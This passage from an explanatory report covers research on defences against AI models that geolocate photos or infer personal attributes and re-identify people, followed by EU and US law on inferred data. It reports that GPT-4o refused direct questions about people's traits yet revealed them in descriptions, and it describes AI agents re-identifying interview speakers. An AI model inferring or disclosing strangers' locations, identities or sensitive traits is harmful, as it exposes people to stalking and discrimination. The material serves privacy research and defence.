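Platforms often shrink and compress uploads, which could remove such fine changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that compression slightly strengthens the protection, because the average error grew. But on a subset of especially vulnerable photos, the share that Claude placed within 1 km rose from 0% to 10% after compression, and GPT-5's share rose from 0% to 3%. Both are still well below the 20% or more for unprotected photos.

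Newer models are a bigger worry. Shi and colleagues point out that changes fitted to today's models may quickly become outdated. The five models tested all date from 2025. A poster can't update copies that other people have saved.

### Planting a false location

Shi and colleagues' own defence, GeoShift, changes what the photo shows. A model first lists features that would be hard to alter, such as climate, plants and how built-up the area is. It then picks a distant place that shares them and plans a few small edits to suggest that place. An image editor carries these out, and the software can add a faint watermark naming the false place. In one example, GeoShift made a photo of a tall ship in San Diego look as if it had been taken in Sydney. The editor changed the ship's name from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", swapped the American flag for an Australian one and altered two pieces of text.

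| Defence | GPT-5-mini within 1 km | GPT-5-mini within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint watermark only | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Clues removed | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Photo regenerated to suggest the false place | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

GeoShift probably works better than removing clues because the clues it leaves alone, such as the climate, fit the false place as well as the true one. It also doesn't depend on a particular model's weaknesses. Edits planned by Gemini 3 Flash misled both GPT-5-mini and Gemini itself, which located 3.8% of photos to within 1 km, down from 25.7%. When a smaller model that anyone can run at home planned the edits, GPT-5-mini located 5.5% of photos to within 1 km. Protecting a photo cost three to six cents and took less than a minute.

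In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the intruder's model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. In the other 35%, the photo contained something too distinctive to edit away. Photos that models still placed within 1 km of their true location had received slightly more edits than those whose estimated location the defence moved by more than 200 km, presumably because they had contained more clues. Intruders who knew how the defence worked located at most 9% of photos to within 1 km and 27% to within 25 km, under a more lenient scoring rule.

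Shi and colleagues measured usefulness by how closely the edited image resembled the original, and GeoShift did well. But after the edit, a photo meant to show friends a trip to San Diego appears to come from Sydney. A statistical agency can swap values between records because its users want averages, and the errors largely cancel out over thousands of rows. The error in a single photo can't be averaged out, so viewers see a false location.

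Protection is also harder when someone posts several photos of the same street. If GeoShift moves one to Sydney and another to Cape Town, an intruder can tell that at least one location is false. Shi and colleagues propose choosing one false place for the whole set, but an unedited photo from three years ago would still show the real street.

### Coarser answers

A model can generalise by naming the city when it could have named the street. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make four small open models do this only when it was appropriate for the photo. They used 1,198 images for which people had already judged the right level of detail. For a private home, that might be only the continent. For other images it was the country or city, and for a public landmark it was the exact place.

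The team found that a model's internal state, just before it starts to answer, predicts the right level better than the answer itself does. This state is a long list of numbers, h. They averaged the states for each level and found a direction, a, that runs from "exact place" to "no location". A new image's position along it is

u = (h − h̄) · a,

where h̄ is the average state over all the images used to build the system. Two cut-off points convert u into a level. If the level is "no location", the software adds numbers to the model's state as it writes, which makes the answer vaguer. If it is "exact place", the software adds different numbers that make the answer more specific. It leaves the middle level alone.

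| Model | Right level, before | Right level, after | Too much detail, before | Too much detail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40% | 54% | 23% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39% | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33% | 54% | 26% | 19% |

A model that always withheld the location would have been right for 98 of the 243 test images, or 40%. The unmodified models did no better than this on average, while the steered models did clearly better. Steering lowered general ability by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 tests.

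The results on Luo and colleagues' photos are much weaker. The team rebuilt the directions with examples from that set, and accuracy rose for all four models, to between 30% and 44%. But 65 of the 101 test photos showed private spaces, where the right answer was to give no location. A model that always withheld the location would have been right 64% of the time and never revealed too much.

Each model needs its own directions, and only someone who controls the model can apply them. A provider could quickly protect millions of old photos this way, but only from people who use its service.

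### Refusing to answer

A website that builds census tables on request can reject a query that would isolate a few people. This works only if it also rejects other queries that would reveal the same figures, such as those for the two overlapping age groups in the earlier example. Models have a similar problem when they refuse a question about a person in a photo, because other questions could reveal the same information.

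*Safe-LLaVA*, which Kim and colleagues released in 2025, includes a test of whether models disclose the age, gender, race, eye colour and weight of people in images. The test is called PRISM but is unrelated to the PRISM benchmark of invented users. It asks about these traits directly and also asks for open descriptions. GPT-4o refused every direct question but often mentioned the same traits when asked to describe a picture. It scored an average of 80 out of 100 for keeping them out of its descriptions, and 36 on a sentence-level version of the score. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused fewer than 9% of direct questions and scored 57 and 5 on the same two description measures.

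Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the training data. They used GPT-4o to edit the examples used to train LLaVA, an open model. If a question was about one of the five traits, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a refusal. If an answer mentioned a trait the question wasn't about, it made the wording more general, so "a young Asian man" became "a person". It left everything else unchanged. In a manual check of 500 examples, GPT-4o had correctly cleaned 132 of the 146 that revealed a trait and had wrongly flagged 28 that did not. On five general tests with the questions about people removed, the retrained model scored higher than the original on three and less than a point lower on the other two.

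Instructing a model to keep such traits private did much less. Four open models given that instruction refused between 0% and 30% of direct questions, depending on the model, the wording and the AI judge marking the answers.

*PrivMark* (2026) aims to protect the same five traits by changing pixels. Half of its 400 test images come from Safe-LLaVA's PRISM, chosen because they clearly show a person. Neither project deals with what a model can infer from a room, and a model trained never to mention anyone's age could still read the name on the lanyard.

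### Checking a post before it goes up

An agency has trained staff who review a file before release, but most people who post photos have to rely on their own judgement. A survey of 240 American adults suggests that this judgement is poor. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each participant four synthetic comments, each chosen to reveal one attribute, and asked which of eight attributes an AI model could infer. Participants spotted the revealed attribute 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), which is the attribute the lanyard would reveal.

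The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with much the same instructions, and a tool designed to remove personal information succeeded at most 24% of the time.

Participants mostly paraphrased, which tends to leave the clue in place. Among 124 rewrites examined more closely, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting words 63%, using more general terms 67% and making the text ambiguous 71%. The researchers had tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are too high to apply to rewrites in general, but they suggest which strategies work better.

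One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich. One participant called the palace a "local ghost story spot", replaced the monarch with a man and dropped the word "ornate". These changes prevented the inference because the monarch and the ornate halls were also clues to Munich.

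Staab and colleagues automated this kind of editing with adversarial anonymisation. One model tries to infer the writer's attributes, another edits the text to block the inference, and the two repeat the process. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, retested it with GPT-4o as the editor. On one set of synthetic comments, GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring attributes fell from 71% to 26%. The protection also worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken no part in the editing and whose accuracy fell from 68% to 26%. On a second set, GPT-4o was still right 42% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%.

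Yan and colleagues' own version also gives the editor the words the inference depends on most. It reduced those last two figures to 34% and 35%, with a small further loss in text quality. It cut an older open model's accuracy from 74% to 7% on location and from 79% to 53% on gender. Because 53% is close to what a coin toss would achieve, the rewriting may have removed nearly everything the text revealed about gender, though the researchers see gender as a weak point for rewriting.

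Hiding attributes doesn't necessarily stop an intruder from finding the person. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 interviews from Anthropic's collection that an earlier attack had linked to particular people or small groups. They protected the interviews in several ways, then had three AI models search the web for the speakers. They also used 4,758 pairings, each joining a fact about the speaker to a point the speaker made. The last column gives the share of these pairings that remained recoverable.

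| Protection | Speakers identified, of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| A single rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| A single rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, covering eight fixed attributes | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, with attributes added for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
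| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

In AURA, the researchers' own method, a model with web search first looks for details that could identify the particular speaker. AURA then edits the text repeatedly to find which passages need to change, and rewrites only those. It generates several versions and chooses the one that reveals least, or, if there is a tie, the one that keeps the most content. Looking for unexpected details improved privacy most, which fits the earlier finding that nobody can list a text's quasi-identifiers in advance. With only 53 interviews, even a result of zero is compatible with a true identification rate of about 6%. Some versions of AURA chose what to hide without help from any of the three searching models, and they protected speakers about as well. The researchers still warn that stronger models may find clues these ones missed.

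An estimate of k, the number of people who fit a text, could also guide the rewriting. Li and colleagues, who adapted BRANCH to chatbot queries, tried this with six small models that rewrite a user's query before passing it to a more powerful one. They adjusted the small models' instructions to reward good final answers and a high score on

100 × log₂(k) / log₂(400 million).

Each doubling of k adds 3.5 points, so a k of 30, as in the kitchen photo, would score 17. The rewritten queries already averaged about 95 for most models, equivalent to a k of roughly 150 million, which left little room for improvement. Five models' scores changed by less than two points, and the sixth's fell by four. Li and colleagues suspect that many rewritten queries contained nothing the estimator could count, so it defaulted to the full 400 million. Leaks of names and other explicit identifiers fell from 29% to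 11% for one model but rose from 35% to 67% for another, since the adjustment did not reward preventing them.

All these rewriting tests used text alone. A tool that changed "finally off nights" to "new routine" would leave the lanyard visible on the door, and thirty people would still match the photo.

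## How the law treats inferred attributes

Editing a photo doesn't change the copies other people already have, so the people in it depend partly on legal limits on how those copies are used. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. It also exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover a neighbour who shows the kitchen photo to a chatbot out of curiosity, but it does cover an insurer or data broker that does the same.

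### Singling out, linkability and inference

The Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection, turned the statisticians' distinctions into legal tests in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). It listed three risks that anonymisation has to prevent.

| Risk | Definition | Earlier example | Nearest kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Isolating records that identify an individual | Carl Dunn's row, the only one for a male bus driver born in 1961 | Identity disclosure, though a name isn't needed |
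| Linkability | Linking two or more records about the same person or group | Weld's hospital record and the voter list | Identity disclosure, if one of the records has a name |
| Inference | Deducing an attribute from other attributes "with significant probability" | Nadia's diabetes | Attribute or inferential disclosure |

The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. The draft defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so singling someone out doesn't require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits. By this definition, an advertiser who targets a pseudonymous account has identified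 its owner.

In Opinion 05/2014, the Article 29 Working Party considered the main flaw of k-anonymity to be that it doesn't prevent inference, for the reason Nadia's class illustrates. El Emam and Álvarez (2015), in *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, thought the opinion clarified some topics but did little for others, and questioned whether its advice matched good practice in disclosure control.

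### What an inference has to add

The 2014 definition of inference has no baseline. Under a literal reading, the published smoking studies would count as a risk to Mr. S. Statistical institutes left out inferential disclosure because of results like this.

Under the EDPB's draft, an inference counts against a dataset only if it is "specific" and "meaningful". It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the dataset, and go beyond what general knowledge or population data would reveal. One way to check is to produce the release with and without the person's records. If the inference works equally well both times, it came from population patterns rather than that person's records. Differential privacy uses the same comparison.

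In one of the draft's examples, someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The general statement remains anonymous, but "Connor likes green" is personal data. By the same reasoning, an insurer's note that Mr. S has a raised risk of cancer is personal data, even though the smoking studies remain anonymous.

A footnote brings the test close to the imputation baseline by requiring that the release lead to a significantly different belief about the person than population data would support. In the gluten-free flour example, the estimated chance of coeliac disease rose from 1% to 23%, which should qualify, but the EDPB doesn't define "significantly".

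The EDPB took comments on the draft guidelines until 30 October 2026. The final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, people are identifiable only if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB explains that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a method may fail this test if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice because the method is impossible, is prohibited by law, or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

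An anonymous post could become personal data, without anyone changing it, because linking it to a name has become cheaper. Suppose a marketing company would earn $20 from each anonymous post it could link to a name. Five hours of human research per person, as in the agencies' test, would cost about $150 at $30 an hour, so the company wouldn't do it. With an AI agent at $2.24 per attempt, the company could fail several times for each success and still make money.

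The EDPB expects AI agents to make it cheaper to re-identify people and to search for supporting information. If identification becomes likely enough, anonymous data become personal again, and anyone still using them has to comply with the GDPR. The EDPB therefore advises holders to reassess their data from time to time. But a cheaper search still can't find a source that doesn't exist, such as a public list of people who have just finished night shifts.

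The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in a dataset, since motives are hard to prove and can change. The draft lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among possible intruders. An AI company's terms of use may forbid customers to identify strangers, but a contractual ban isn't a prohibition by law, and under the draft it could only supplement technical barriers.

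### Identifiability depends on who holds the data

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party said that if an organisation removes names from individual records but keeps the originals, the copy without names remains personal data for everyone. The Court of Justice took a different view in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

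The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, gives three main findings:

- The comments related to their authors, because a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and is necessarily closely linked to that person.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent people other than the original holder from identifying anyone.
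- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The duty to inform belongs to the relationship between the SRB and the people whose data it collected, so what matters is what the SRB could identify when it collected the comments.

The Court set aside the earlier judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) and sent the case back to the lower court.

If a platform gives a research team thousands of home photos without the usernames, the photos are still personal data for the platform, which knows whose they are. Whether they are personal data for the researchers depends on whether the researchers could find that out. Removing usernames may achieve little if the photos are still public, because an image search could lead to the original post.

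Under the EDPB's draft, the photos also become personal data for the researchers if the researchers are reasonably likely to pass them on to someone who may be able to identify the posters. The draft cites *OC v Commission*, a case about an EU press release. Because the release was intended for journalists, the Court judged identifiability from the position of investigative journalists, who are better at research than most readers. A public photo is likewise available to people with the best search tools.

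### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have amended the GDPR's definition of personal data so that the same data could be personal for one holder and not for another. Data would not have been personal for a company that couldn't identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. The provision on later recipients conflicts with the EDPB's draft.

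The EU's data protection authorities objected. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition but would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations were to begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The outcome makes little difference for a photo on an account in the poster's real name, but it matters more for collections of photos without names, like the research team's.

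### Sensitive facts that someone has to deduce

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022 the Court of Justice decided whether this protection covers facts that the data only imply.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law that required people in public service to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. Lithuania published much of this online. The declarations didn't ask about sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the partner's name.

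The Court held that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. The GDPR could be read more narrowly, because it protects data "revealing" ethnic origin, politics or religion but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Court rejected this reading because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others and would not fit the GDPR as a whole. According to another firm, Pinsent Masons, the Court also ruled out publishing online the names of partners and close relatives of heads of publicly funded bodies.

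A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, but the flour is weak evidence of coeliac disease. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about medicines ordered from an online pharmacy, the Court treated the orders as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. The Court accepted some degree of probability as enough but gave no figure. If 23% is enough, many photos of homes contain sensitive data, since a prayer mat or a walking stick would also count.

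The ruling is easier to apply to whoever makes the deduction. An insurer whose model writes "probable coeliac disease" next to a name has recorded health information, whether or not the photo itself counts as health data. The insurer might rely on the exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public", but that argument is weak because the poster published only a picture of flour.

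### The ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some of these inferences. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that categorise individual people based on their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data are personal data obtained through technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or fingerprints. The ban has exceptions, including one for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

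The kitchen photo contains no face, body or voice, so a model has no biometric data to use and could infer the poster's religion from a calendar of saints' days without breaking this ban. The ban's list of attributes also leaves out health, income, occupation and home address, so a model could guess those even from a selfie. Other rules still apply, and under C-184/20 the religious inference would probably count as sensitive data.

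Research on dating photos shows that whether the ban applies can depend on the method. Wang and Kosinski's system, which predicted sexual orientation from faces, is close to what the ban describes. Dawei Wang's model predicts the same trait from photo backgrounds alone, so it could fall outside the ban. The ban therefore protects people most when their faces are visible and does little to prevent inferences from belongings or captions.

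### Identifiers and inferences in American law

Organisations in the United States also de-identify data mainly for legal reasons, because the law regulates data that identify people (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining de-identification*). But the country has no general federal law like the GDPR.

The health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, allow two ways to de-identify health data. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 types of identifier and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Under the other, an expert uses statistical methods to determine that the risk of identification is very small. Safe Harbor is easier to follow. Its list includes full-face photographs but doesn't mention pictures of rooms. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't apply to a stranger studying a nurse's public account.

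California's consumer privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it holds on them are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. This matters for social media because the law excludes much publicly available information, so the kitchen photo might be excluded while a profile based on it is covered. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it wouldn't cover a stalker.

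### Whether a wrong inference is covered

If a model wrongly infers from a photo of someone's flour that they have coeliac disease, the inference is still personal data under the GDPR because it is about an identifiable person. The Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The person can also ask for the error to be corrected. California law also gives people a right to correction.

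Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset can count as anonymous even if someone can use it to make unreliable guesses about people. In one example, someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, but only one estimate is reliable and the person can't tell which. The EDPB considers this method too ineffective to count against the dataset's anonymity. Each estimate is still personal data about the employee it names.

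That makes sense as a test of what the dataset reveals, but it leaves out the harm to people when someone acts on a wrong guess about their salary. The Article 29 Working Party warned in 2014 that a wrong attribution can sometimes put a person at greater risk than a correct one. The 1,000 people wrongly matched to the recovery forum are an example. They have rights over the false records about them, but they can use those rights only if they find out the records exist.

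Better source data would prevent only some of these errors. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that companies scraping the web to train generative AI use reliable sources, record dates and validate the data. The kitchen photo could meet all three recommendations and still lead to a wrong inference about the poster if the lanyard belongs to their partner.

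A probability is harder to correct than a plain statement. A blood test can disprove an insurer's record that a customer "has coeliac disease". But if the insurer records a 23% chance, based on the flour in a photo, a negative test doesn't show that the estimate was wrong when the insurer made it. The customer could ask the insurer to update the figure using the test result, but would have to disclose medical information that wasn't in the photo.
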